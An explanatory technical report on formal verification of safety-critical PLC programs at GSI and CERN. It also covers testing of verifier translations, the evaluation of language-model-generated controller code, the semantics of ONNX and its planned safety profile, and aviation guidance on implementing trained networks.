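*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) is about the program for the Personnel Access System at FAIR, an international accelerator complex under development at GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt. The system keeps people out of areas with beam. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this is the first case in which one organisation entrusted another with formally verifying a complete safety-critical controller project.

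The system is difficult to get right because FAIR runs beam in some areas while people work in others. In *The Personnel Access System for FAIR*, Gaßmann, Salinas and colleagues count 19 areas and 86 doors with safety switches, and expect 34 areas and about 111 doors in the medium term. If someone enters an area without permission, the system forces one of nine groups of components, such as two bending magnets, into a state that keeps the beam out of that area. Before an area closes, staff search it and confirm the search with a key switch. In another mode, each person takes a key on entering, and the beam stays off while any key is missing.

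The program runs on Siemens safety controllers and has too many possible configurations for GSI to test them all. According to GSI (2021), the software collaboration with CERN began in the second quarter of 2020, and tests of a prototype with three controllers took place in November 2021. That period covers writing and integrating the software, but not verifying it.

Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another verified it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present this division of work as the independence specified in IEC 61511-1 for checking critical software, although the programming and verification teams had the same employer.

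### Requirements as tables and diagrams

PLCverif cannot check a program against ordinary prose, so the teams put the requirements into stricter notations, most of which the guidelines to IEC 61511 mention. For logic without memory they used cause-and-effect matrices like this one:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | A1 | A1 |
| Input 2 | A1 | A1 |
| Input 3 | NA2 | A1 |
| Input 4 | NA2 | A1 |

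An output switches on when all its inputs marked A1 are on or when all its inputs marked NA2 are off. Output 1 is therefore on when inputs 1 and 2 are both on or when inputs 3 and 4 are both off. Output 2 is on only when all four inputs are on.

The engineers used state machines for operating modes, logic diagrams for combinations of conditions, and tables listing which inputs set or reset each output. The properties to check come from these documents: the tables give a formula for each output, and the state machines give the permitted changes of mode. Assertions rule out particular states, such as beam in an area that people can enter.

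### Modelling a block with hidden code

The access program uses "know-how-protected" function blocks, whose code Siemens keeps secret. A model checker needs the code to check a block, so the CERN team wrote substitutes. One replaced FDBACK, which monitors a device's feedback signal and raises an error if the signal is wrong for too long.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain the method with a simplified version. In normal operation, ON is off and FEEDBACK is on. If this condition fails for two scans, the block raises an error, which stays until someone acknowledges it. The team read the manual, ran the real block in Siemens's simulator, changed its inputs by hand and recorded the results as a timing diagram:

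| Scan | ON | FEEDBACK | Acknowledge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | either | no |
| 2 | on | on | either | no |
| 3 | on | on | either | no |
| 4 | on | on | off | yes |
| 5 | off | on | off | yes |
| 6 | off | on | on | no |

A spreadsheet turned each row into input values and an assertion, such as "in scan 4 the error is on". The team then wrote its own version of the block, including an on-delay timer, and PLCverif checked it against the six assertions. Where the diagram does not specify an input, PLCverif tried both values. If an assertion failed, the team corrected its version and repeated the check.

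This took considerable work for one block. The full FDBACK needed six spreadsheets of 25 scans each and about 100 lines of code. The substitutes now come with PLCverif, so later projects can reuse them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that the service is cost-effective because it spares the customer training and finds errors early, when they are cheap to fix.

The method shows that the substitute agrees with the real block in the simulated scenarios. If the real block behaves differently in a situation that neither the manual nor the simulations cover, the proof about the whole program is based on an inaccurate substitute.

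The published example also depends on an assumed scan time. Its timer runs for 400 ms, which the code describes as two scans of 200 ms, but the text gives 100 ms as the scan time set in PLCverif. At 100 ms per scan, the timer would still be running in scan 4, so the diagram fits only the 200 ms scan time.

### Mostly gaps in the requirements

By the end of the project, the program matched the formal requirements. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the discrepancies from GSI and other CERN projects into three kinds. The most common was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the document did not describe it correctly. The others were real bugs in the program and small mistakes in the documents, such as a misspelled variable.

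Many of the incomplete requirements concerned priorities. For example, the requirements might switch an output on when signal *up* arrives and off when signal *down* arrives, but not cover both arriving together. In the program, the last IF statement then determines the output. A state machine had the same gap. It allowed a change from manual mode to automatic or forced mode, but didn't define what happens if someone requests both at once. The engineers can specify which request has priority or, if the two can never coincide, state that in the requirements.

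Some counterexamples were false alarms. PLCverif may check a module with every possible value of an input, even though the module that produces that input only ever sets it to false. The requirements engineers knew this but had not written it down. Once they write it down, PLCverif can use it as an assumption.

The proof covers only the program's behaviour under the written requirements. It assumes that the controller executes the program correctly, that the door switches give accurate readings and that the magnets respond. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that requirements sometimes omit hardware faults, and they caution that PLCverif may contain bugs. In *Working Together for Safer Systems*, verification complements testing rather than replacing it.

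A proof does not reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. In the corrected door interlock, the beam can never be on while the door is open. But if someone leaves the key in the turned position, the program sets "Searched" again as soon as the door closes. A person can then walk in and shut the door behind them, and the beam comes on without a new search. Model checking would have found this in two scans if the property had required a new turn of the key after every opening of the door.

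### Testing the translation

Every verifier of this kind depends on its translation of the controller program into a model. If the translation leaves something out, the model checker's result may be correct for the model but wrong for the program. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior tested the translation in ESBMC-PLC in *K-ESBMC*, a July 2026 preprint. ESBMC-PLC reads ladder diagrams and uses ESBMC, a bounded model checker originally for C and similar languages.

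They wrote an executable definition of ladder diagrams for an independent comparison. This definition, also called K-ESBMC, uses the same framework as K-ST, Wang and colleagues' definition of structured text, and adds contacts, coils, timers, counters and the scan cycle.

Dantas and colleagues first had to show that K-ESBMC itself was correct. They ran OpenPLC's C code for three timers and two counters on the same inputs as K-ESBMC and compared the outputs after every scan. In the final version, all five blocks matched on every scan. In earlier versions, the timers switched one scan too early because they counted the scan in which the input changed, and a counter continued past its preset. The team also proved by machine seven statements about the rules for contacts, coils and latches, but has no such proofs for timers and counters.

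K-ESBMC therefore follows OpenPLC, which may not always follow the standard. Wang and colleagues had found bugs in OpenPLC, but the clearest concerned arithmetic, and K-ESBMC handles only on/off logic, timers and counters.

Dantas and colleagues then compared K-ESBMC with ESBMC on 13 public benchmark programs, such as tank, elevator and traffic-light controllers. They ran each program through every combination of its inputs, three times over, or through a sample of 48 combinations if there were more than 48. A program counted as unsafe if any scan broke one of its properties. Because this tests each program on only one long sequence of inputs, a "safe" verdict from K-ESBMC is weaker than a proof.

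The two tools agreed on 10 of the 13 programs. All three disagreements involved timers, and Dantas and colleagues attribute them to two defects in ESBMC's translation:

- In diagrams stored in a simple format, ESBMC let a timer's output take any value at any time. It reported that a traffic-light controller could give green in both directions, with a counterexample in which all four phases were active at once. A real chain of timers never reaches that state.
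- In diagrams stored in the full graphical format, ESBMC skipped the timer and everything that depended on it. This led it to certify a stairwell light as safe.

The evidence for the first defect is strong. In a minimal program with one button, one timer and one lamp, ESBMC reported a violation that K-ESBMC, OpenPLC, CBMC and the model checker NuSMV all ruled out. The four results are not fully independent, as Dantas and colleagues acknowledge, because CBMC checked code generated by OpenPLC's compiler and the NuSMV model used the same kind of timer.

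Two of the three disagreements involve the traffic light, and one of these concerns the variant that the benchmark labels unsafe. K-ESBMC passed that variant, which doesn't fit well with the claim that it reproduces the violation in every unsafe program. The controller also gets stuck in its north-south phase, so drivers from the east and west wait forever. It never gives green in both directions, and no property in the benchmark forbids the endless wait.

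### The stairwell light

The stairwell controller switches a light on when a motion sensor detects someone and keeps it on for a while afterwards with an off-delay timer. The benchmark's property requires the light to be on only if the sensor is active or the manual switch is on. K-ESBMC ran the program with a single pulse from the sensor and the manual switch off:

| Scan | Motion sensor | Light | Property |
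|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | holds |
| 1 | on | on | holds |
| 2 | off | on | violated |
| 3 | off | on | violated |

ESBMC printed a warning that it did not yet model such timer outputs, then reported that verification had succeeded. Without the timer, the light never came on in its model, so nothing could break the rule. OpenPLC showed the same behaviour as K-ESBMC, so ESBMC's result was wrong.

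Dantas and colleagues describe the program as hazardous, which seems too strong. A stairwell light is supposed to stay on after the sensor stops detecting someone, and an engineer who saw this trace would probably correct the property and keep the program. The defect in ESBMC is still serious, because ESBMC would also skip the timer if the output controlled a beam or a valve.

These results do not apply to PLCverif. Dantas and colleagues could not test it on the same programs because it reads Siemens languages and not the PLCopen file format.

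### How much a set of properties covers

Dantas and colleagues made 60 altered versions of two programs to find out how many faults the benchmark properties would catch. For example, they reversed a contact or replaced an on-delay timer with an off-delay timer. Forty versions behaved differently from the original in at least one scan, but the benchmark properties caught only 11 of them, or about 27 per cent. Properties written specifically to observe each construct in a second set of 15 small programs caught 32 of 73, or 44 per cent.

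A check that misses a fault has not necessarily failed, because the fault may not violate the property being checked. For example, a program that opens a valve too rarely can satisfy the rule that the valve must never open without a bottle underneath. A factory would still want to know about this fault and would need another property to detect it.

K-ESBMC cannot run the nine-number tank network, which uses fractions. In *Application of formal methods to critical control systems at CERN*, Fernández Adiego announced plans to extend formal verification to control systems that contain neural networks. Researchers have developed separate proof tools for these networks.

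### Controller programs written by language models

Large language models can now write structured text from a description in ordinary language. The same request may produce a different program each time, but once an engineer chooses one and loads it, the controller runs that fixed program, and the language model stays outside the plant. The rules of IEC 61131-3 apply to the program exactly as they do to one written by a person, and compilers and model checkers work on it without any change.

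But the programs are often wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, collected 301 programming tasks, each with a reference program that two controller engineers had reviewed. They asked eight models for solutions, using four methods, and compared each solution's outputs with the reference program's after every scan. Of the 9,632 attempts, 84 per cent compiled and 72 per cent matched the reference throughout. The best model without extra tools, GPT-5.5, reached 84 per cent.

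One failure had the same cause as the faulty door interlock. In a shift register, each bit should take the old value of the bit before it. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the wrong order, so the new value passed through every bit in one scan and 1111 became 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later a reset cleared both versions, and their outputs agreed again. Infrequent comparisons can miss such brief errors. Comparing outputs only after the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157 programs with wrong behaviour, and comparing them after every fifth scan would have missed 34.

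Chen and colleagues did not use a model checker. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, did. They work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, and their system SemaPLC makes a language model compile its program, run it and repair it before delivery. They judged the results with PLCverif and nuXmv on 117 tasks with 607 properties, which the language models did not have access to. They also ran three earlier systems, including AutoPLC from 2025, on the same tasks:

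| System | Mean pass rate over seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC without its tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

With SemaPLC, 99.2 per cent of the programs compiled on average, so compilation said very little about whether a program would pass.

A "pass" also requires only 80 per cent of the properties to hold. A task has about five on average, so a program can pass while violating one. For a door interlock, the violated property could be the rule about the beam. On the other hand, Tu and colleagues counted a property as failed whenever the checker returned no verdict, which makes the rates too low. In a separate analysis, the checker returned no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with an on-delay timer. This is a limit of the set-up rather than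 of model checking, since the CERN team used PLCverif on a block that contains such a timer.

The ranking of the systems is uncertain because each new system's developers ran the comparison. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC and ran it with GPT-4o on their own tasks, it solved 46 per cent, whereas GPT-4o alone solved 73 per cent. Their version worked under limits on cost and time, so this is not a fair test of the original either. In that trial, SemaPLC's own checks accepted 75 programs, six of which gave wrong outputs.

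Even with a better generator, someone must still decide what the program should do. SemaPLC derives its runtime tests from the same description as the program, and Tu and colleagues warn that a misreading of that description can affect both. The program would then pass its tests while doing the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues have the same concern about their own generator, in which one model writes both the tests and the code.

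Properties written in advance by others avoid this shared misreading but can contain other errors. When controller engineers audited the 117 tasks for Tu and colleagues, they found defects in the checks for 43 of them. Some properties contained wrong constants or contradicted each other. Others were true of every possible program, so a model checker would have proved them for any code.

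## ONNX and its planned safety-related profile

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for trained models, is the nearest counterpart to a common controller language for neural networks. Facebook and Microsoft introduced it in 2017, and according to ONNX's *working groups* it joined LF AI, a foundation for open-source AI projects, in November 2019. An engineer can train a network in one program, save it as an ONNX file and run it in another program, called a runtime, on different hardware. Some industrial controllers can also run these files. In a survey for *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), about half of the respondents used ONNX converters.

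### The valve network as a model file

ONNX files are binary, but there is also a text notation, which mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* explains with a small example. In this notation, the nine-number network that controls the tank's inlet valve looks roughly like this:

```
<
  ir_version: 10,
  opset_import: ["" : 21]
>
Valve (float[1,2] tank) => (float[1,1] opening)
<
  float[2,2] W1 = {-5.0, -2.0, 0.5, 1.0},
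  float[2]   B1 = {4.2, 1.5},
  float[2,1] W2 = {0.6, 0.4},
  float[1]   B2 = {0.1},
  float low = {0.0},
  float high = {1.0}
>
{
  sums = Gemm(tank, W1, B1)
  ab = Relu(sums)
  raw = Gemm(ab, W2, B2)
  opening = Clip(raw, low, high)
}
```

The top block gives the versions of the file format and the operator set. An operator is a named elementary computation, such as a matrix multiplication, and an operator set is a catalogue of them. The empty quotation marks stand for ONNX's default operator set.

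The line beginning with "Valve" declares the graph, its input and its output. Both the input and the output are tensors, which are numeric arrays with any number of dimensions. The type float[1,2] means one row of two 32-bit floating-point numbers, here the level and the outflow. The next block contains the initializers, or stored constants. W1, B1, W2 and B2 hold the nine trained numbers, and "low" and "high" are the limits of the valve opening.

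The last block lists the nodes, each of which applies one operator to named tensors. At a level of 0.8 and an outflow of 0.6, a runtime works through them in order:

1. Gemm (general matrix multiplication) multiplies the input row by W1 and adds B1. The first result is −5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 4.2 = 0.5, and the second is −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 1.5 = 0.5.
2. Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. There are none here, so both values stay at 0.5.
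3. The second Gemm computes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.
4. Clip would cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The opening remains 0.6.

### What the specification makes binding

One normative, or binding, document specifies the semantics of the ONNX format, and a set of schema files, also normative, specifies its syntax. Comments in the schema files are not binding where they conflict with the semantics document.

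The specification treats a model that only computes outputs as a stateless function, so the same input should always produce the same output unless the model uses random numbers. Such a model therefore cannot store the tank program's "filling" bit. A PLC program would have to store the bit, pass it to the network as an extra input and save the new value from an extra output. ONNX also has no scan cycle, task priorities or on-delay timers, so an ONNX file can replace a function in a PLC program but not the whole program.

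ONNX graphs have no state, so they avoid an ambiguity of function block diagrams, where stored variables can make the result depend on the manufacturer's order of evaluation. Nodes in an ONNX graph cannot form a cycle, and each node output needs a unique name. A runtime can execute two independent nodes in either order and get the same result.

Since version 7 of the file format, ONNX can also describe a model that is still training. Such a model has stored state and three methods, which initialise the state, perform a training step and compute an output from the current weights. A component that keeps learning in a plant could therefore have a standard description.

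The weights of a frozen network can still change. If a tensor is both an initializer and an input of the graph, its stored value is only a default, and a runtime may let the calling program replace it. If the valve file listed W1 as an input beside "tank", a PLC program could supply different weights in every scan. Developers can also keep large weights in a separate file, and the checksum that would reveal a change to that file is optional.

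The ONNX specification is stricter than IEC 61131-3 about partial support. A controller manufacturer may support only some of the features in the IEC's tables, whereas an ONNX implementation must support every operator in the sets a model imports or reject the model. But anyone may define their own operator set, and a model that uses it runs only on implementations that support it. Manufacturers' extensions to structured text limit portability in the same way.

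### How often the operators change

According to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters*, ONNX had published 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates, or about 12 updates per set. IEC 61131-3, by comparison, had no new edition between 2013 and 2025.

These updates are less disruptive than one might expect from their number. The specification forbids changing the meaning of a stable operator, so in practice developers publish a changed operator as a new version under the same name. The operator-set number in the model file determines which version applies.

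The operator set number matters because it can change a model's output. Softmax, for example, turns a group of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. With default settings and an input tensor of shape [1,2,2] containing four zeros, Softmax under operator set 11 treats the four values as a single group and returns 0.25 for each. Under set 13, it treats each pair as a group and returns 0.5 for each. An engineer who copied this node unchanged from a set 11 file into a set 13 file would therefore get values twice as large.

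A plant can freeze a file along with its version number, so later operator sets do not change what the file means. The runtime is harder to freeze. A security update to it released ten years later must still implement the old Softmax correctly.

### Results that the definitions leave open

A version number helps only if the definition it refers to is complete. ONNX's definition of Cast, which converts numbers from one type to another, explicitly leaves some results undefined. For example, if a network outputs 300.0 and the actuator needs an 8-bit unsigned integer, which can be at most 255, one runtime might return 255 and another 44 (300 minus 256). But if the 300 is already an integer, the definition requires the runtime to discard the higher bits, so the result is always 44.

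The definition of Relu, y = max(0, x), doesn't specify the output when *x* is "not a number" (NaN), a special floating-point value for invalid results. Suppose the tank's level gauge fails and its driver passes NaN to the valve network. Some implementations of max return the other argument, here 0, so both intermediate values become 0 and the valve opens by 10 per cent. Others return NaN, which spreads through the remaining nodes to the valve command. A safety engineer would want neither result, and the model file doesn't determine which one occurs.

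The arcsine operator has a similar problem with inputs outside the range from −1 to 1, where no real arcsine exists. *Sionnx* (2019) describes a tool that generates conformance tests for ONNX operators. To generate valid tests, the tool needs the permitted types, dimensions and value ranges of an operator's inputs, so its developers created a small language for stating these limits, including the range for arcsine.

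Other operators are defined precisely, but differently from their counterparts in controller languages. For integers, the result of ONNX's Mod normally has the sign of the divisor, so −7 Mod 3 is 2, whereas in structured text it is −1.

ONNX does not fix rounding or the order of additions either. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks and depends on ONNX for the networks themselves, states that ONNX currently has no formal semantics. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is slightly more favorable, stating that ONNX provides a mathematical semantics that "more or less" meets the need for an unambiguous description.

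### What the checker and the tests can find

ONNX includes a checker that tests whether a model file follows the specification. Unlike model checkers for controller programs, it checks the file's structure rather than the network's behavior. In its security assurance case, ONNX (2026) describes the checker as best-effort and warns that a file can pass even if some of its nodes violate the specification. Loading a file does not run the checker, so the user has to run it separately.

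A valid file can also contain the wrong network. PyTorch, a widely used training program, stores weight matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to the listing above. Its exporter adds a setting called transB, which makes Gemm swap them back. If a faulty conversion tool dropped this setting from the first Gemm, that node would return −1.0 and 2.5 in the earlier example instead of 0.5 and 0.5, and the valve would open fully instead of by 60 per cent. The checker would not detect the error, because swapping the rows and columns of a two-by-two matrix doesn't change its shape.

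Developers can check a runtime for errors with ONNX's backend tests, which consist of models with stored inputs and expected outputs. By default, a test accepts a relative error of up to about one part in a thousand, so 0.6005 would pass where 0.6 is expected. This tolerance is sensible for software that has to work on many processors. But the tests cover only the chosen inputs, and they cannot determine the correct result where ONNX's definition leaves it undefined.

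ONNX also has a reference implementation that developers can use for comparison, which computes a model's outputs directly from the operator definitions. The ONNX project does not yet consider it safe for production use on untrusted inputs.

### The SONNX working group

In 2024, ONNX gained a working group for a safety-related profile, usually called SONNX (Safe ONNX). A profile is a restricted and more exact version of a standard for a particular use. PLCopen's safety specification plays much the same role for IEC 61131-3 by limiting what programmers may do in ladder and function block diagrams. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the SONNX group as "still embryonic" as of January 2025.

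Airbus and IRT Saint Exupéry, a French aerospace research institute, lead the group together. *Dependable AI*, by the Portuguese software company Critical Software, lists the company itself, Airbus, Thales, ONERA (the French aerospace laboratory), CEA (a French public research organisation that began with nuclear energy), IRT and the University of Minho among the participants. The list includes no PLC manufacturer, and the needs of aviation, such as aircraft certification, have clearly influenced the work.

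The group wants a model file to have only one possible meaning, whether a runtime interprets the file directly or a tool translates it into code. Critical Software also mentions traceability: an engineer should be able to trace each part of the implementation back to the part of the model it came from. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference on electronic design, Jenn added that the profile should not diverge from the ONNX standard.

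For each operator, the group writes an informal specification for human readers that describes the operator in words, in mathematical notation and by example. For Relu, the description might be "replaces every negative element with zero", the formula Y[i] = max(0, X[i]), and the example an input of [−0.8, 0.5] with an output of [0, 0.5]. The specification also lists restrictions on inputs and attributes, and shows which are already in ONNX and which the profile adds.

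Reshape, which rearranges a tensor's values into a new shape, is one operator that a profile could simplify. By default, a 0 in the target shape copies the corresponding dimension from the input, and a −1 stands for a dimension to be calculated from the others. A tensor of shape [2,6] with the target [0,−1,3] therefore becomes [2,2,3]. Another setting, allowzero, changes the meaning of the 0. A profile could forbid these options and require the file to contain [2,2,3]. This would rarely be a limitation in a controller, because its tensors usually have the same shape in every scan.

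Jenn's condition is easy to satisfy for restrictions like this, because a restricted file is still a valid ONNX file and any ordinary runtime can load it. It is harder to satisfy where the profile must define behaviour that ONNX leaves open. If SONNX decided that Relu must return NaN when given NaN, a runtime that returns 0 would still conform to ONNX but not to the profile. That runtime could still load and run the file, but only a runtime that conforms to the profile would guarantee the required behaviour, so a plant would need evidence about its runtime as well as its file.

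In an early-stage proposal for building classifiers for safety functions, Doran and Veljanovska (2024) based their workflow on an extended ONNX description that contains more information than the standard requires. This suits a single development process, but developers of other tools would have to add support for the extensions.

SONNX's profile was still under development in 2026. Jenn's talk presented "initial results". IRT Saint Exupéry planned an internship from March to August to specify further operators, prove the specifications and generate code from them. The internship offer, *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025), also included integrating the code into Aidge, a platform for running networks, together with CEA and ONERA. The offer's title seems to belong to another project.

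The finished document will not automatically become part of ONNX. Under the project's rules, working groups are temporary and submit their results to standing special interest groups for approval. Working groups also don't own their results in the long term, so someone else would have to maintain the profile after the group disbands.

### Operators with machine-checked proofs

Two papers from the group were due to appear in 2026. One, on operators, was accepted for SAIV, a symposium on AI verification held in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. Its accompanying code, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers some of SONNX's operators, including addition, matrix multiplication, convolution and sigmoid. Convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image or a series of measurements. Sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

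The researchers wrote the formal specifications in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. A programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Why3 turns this into logical statements and passes them to automatic provers. Some of the proofs also depend on steps that a person chose in Why3's editor.

Each operator has an abstract level and a concrete level. At the abstract level, addition takes two tensors and returns one in which every element is the sum of the corresponding elements. Nothing at this level refers to computer memory. The concrete level is a program with loops and arrays, written so that Why3 can translate it into C. The proof must show that the program refines the abstract definition, meaning that the definition allows every result the program produces.

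Much of this work concerns the position of numbers in memory. A computer stores a matrix as one long row, so the program needs a rule for finding each element. With two columns, and counting from zero, the element in row *i* and column *j* is at position 2*i* + *j*. In the valve network, row 1, column 0 of W1 is therefore at position 2, where the file has 0.5. The proof must show that every position lies within the array and that the loop reaches each element. A typical argument shows that if the first *k* results are correct before a pass through the loop, the first *k* + 1 are correct after it, so all of them are correct at the end.

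The repository also specifies one complete network, a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and applies a sigmoid to it. Critical Software reports that the researchers demonstrated how to prove properties of networks such as robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not change the answer. For a logistic regression, the proof is simple arithmetic. If the weights are 3 and −2 and neither input changes by more than 0.01, the sum changes by at most 0.05, so a sum of 0.4 stays positive and the network's decision does not change. In larger networks, the activation functions make such proofs much harder.

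The second paper, for the OVERLAY 2026 workshop, deals with whole graphs. Its abstract semantics is non-deterministic, so it allows more than one execution. The definition shouldn't require a particular execution order, because an optimised runtime could reasonably use another. The concrete implementation is deterministic, and the researchers proved it correct with respect to the abstract semantics.

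The proofs apply to the Why3 programs, which are then automatically translated into C. The repository's build process uses an ordinary compiler to check only the C code's syntax, so it could miss a translation error. *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a 2026 student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, addressed this by applying a second proof tool, Frama-C, to C code generated from Why3 specifications. It reports proofs that the code for matrix multiplication, Clip and Where (an operator that chooses between two values) is memory-safe and gives correct results.

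They also verified the chain of operators in LeNet-5, a 1998 network that recognises handwritten digits, and Frama-C proved all 325 of the statements this required. For this proof, they represented each operator only by a contract, which states what the operator requires and guarantees, with no implementation. The proof shows that the contracts fit together, that the network never reads or writes outside its memory, and that the shapes match from one layer to the next. They leave the arithmetic of convolution to future work, so a convolution that returned only zeros would apparently satisfy its contract. They also leave floating-point rounding to future work.

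Critical Software's main use for the verified code is as an oracle, a trusted implementation whose outputs developers can compare with those of a faster one. The faster version will still need separate evidence. According to the DATE conference session *From models to Implementations*, compiling for speed and proving conformance to the original model require significantly different techniques. K-ST, the executable definition of structured text, likewise serves as an oracle for controller compilers.

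*TorchLean* (2026) presents an alternative to SONNX in which engineers define networks directly in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with explicit rules for floating-point numbers. They can then prove statements about the same definition that they execute, without an informal export step. Like SONNX's proofs, this does not verify every outside program that produces or runs a network. ONNX has the practical advantage that many people already use it.

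### A small profile and newer models

A profile with few operators takes less work to specify and prove, and its runtime has less code that could contain mistakes. A small profile also suits plants that keep their equipment for decades. One objection is that the profile will lag behind the models people want to use. ONNX must constantly add operators to keep up with the training programs, and a group that writes three descriptions, two formal specifications and a proof for every operator will be slower.

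According to draft minutes from January 2026, ONNX's working group on generative AI discussed a new operator for flexible forms of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate parts of a text to each other. The group also considered a storage format for networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Five such weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, so they fit into one byte, which is a fifth less memory than storing each in two bits. A safety profile is unlikely to include either the operator or the format soon.

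An earlier attempt to define a subset of ONNX, by a working group for edge and mobile devices, had stopped by January 2020. The group was supposed to identify the operators that small runtimes must support.

The objection is fairly weak for ordinary control. The valve network needs only Gemm, Relu and Clip. A larger network of the same type would need more weights but no other operators, and convolution already covers many networks that process images. The objection matters more for a machine that must recognise people in unfamiliar surroundings, where a newer type of network might make fewer mistakes. Excluding that network from the profile could make the machine less safe, even though the machine's computation would be better defined.

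ONNX could reduce the lag by defining new operators as functions, which are small graphs of other operators, as it already does for some operators. If a new operator expands into operators that the profile already contains, the profile's definitions cover it too. The generative AI group was moving in this direction with its attention operator, since one reviewer wanted it to use operations on whole tensors, such as Softmax and matrix multiplication. However, a runtime can replace the expansion with its own faster version, so a safety profile would have to forbid this or require evidence that the two versions agree.

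## An Airbus Helicopters study of moving trained networks to embedded hardware

Two runtimes can run the same ONNX file correctly and still return different numbers, because the file does not specify how to round or in what order to add. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, or a little over seven decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around 100 million the gap is 8, so the format has no number between 99,999,992 and 100,000,000.

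Suppose two machines add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in different orders, both following the rules of their number format. The first machine starts with 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which cancel, so its total is 1. The second starts with −100,000,000 and 1. Their exact sum is −99,999,999, which the machine rounds to −100,000,000, so adding 100,000,000 gives 0.

A network adds up many products, and a processor that handles four at a time groups them differently from one that handles them one at a time. The grouping can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. In the nine-number valve network, the first intermediate value is −5*x* + 0.5*y* + 4.2. With a level *x* of 0.8 and an outflow *y* of 0.6, 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.49999976 if the machine adds the two products first, and exactly 0.5 if it adds 0.5*y* to 4.2 first. This difference changes the valve opening by about 0.00000014.

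Processors also differ in when they round. Many have a fused multiply-add, which computes *x* × *y* + *z* and rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A fused multiply-add subtracts 1.02 from the unrounded 1.0201 and leaves 0.0001. Results also differ because software libraries approximate functions such as the exponential with different polynomials.

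### Aviation guidance and its two-stage life cycle

Data scientists train and test a network on a server, but the aircraft runs it on a small processor with other software. Tests on the server count as evidence about the aircraft only if someone can justify the transfer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in a concept paper that gives guidance ahead of formal rules. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint process standard on the same subject, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE.

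*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by engineers at Airbus Helicopters and researchers at ONERA, proposes a way to meet both sets of guidance. Engineers often draw a development process as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The new guidance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, a team trains the network and checks that it is accurate enough. In the second, engineers implement the trained network on the target hardware and check that the implementation matches it.

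An unambiguous description of the model connects the two stages. It contains the operators, their connections and the trained parameter values, but omits details needed only for training, such as the learning rate. The implementers work from this description, so they don't need the training program or the people who used it.

Both documents cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and only failures that aviation classes as Minor or Major. A Major failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. The two classes above it, Hazardous and Catastrophic, involve serious injuries or deaths. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation regulator, the committee states the limit as development assurance level C, where A is the strictest. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment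 calls for a stricter level. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a catastrophic failure in many light aircraft may require only level C, so the level and the failure class don't always match.

ED-324 is still a draft. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The annual report then moved the target to the third quarter, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is odd for a standard that covers only frozen models. The committee's presentation more accurately treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

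EASA is also revising its guidance. It published Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and systems that may work with no person present. A formal proposal for rules, dated 10 November 2025, refers to the draft of ED-324 and was open for comment until March 2026. In September, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

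### Four levels of description

The closer the copy must be to the original network, the more the description has to specify. The Airbus and ONERA team distinguishes four levels, each including the ones before it. The right-hand column applies them to the first formula of the valve network.

| Level | What the description fixes | In the valve network |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | the mathematics | *a* = max(0, −5*x* + 0.5*y* + 4.2), with ideal real numbers |
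| SL1 | number formats, including what happens outside their range | all values are 32-bit floats, so 4.2 becomes about 4.1999998 |
| SL2 | the order of elementary operations and the approximations of functions | multiply −5 by *x*, multiply 0.5 by *y*, add the products, then add 4.2 |
| SL3 | the use of registers, memory and special arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | round to the nearest number after every multiplication, with no fused operation |

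At SL1, the description has to define the result in cases like the earlier conversion of 300.0 to an 8-bit integer. ONNX does not define it, so ONNX does not meet SL1.

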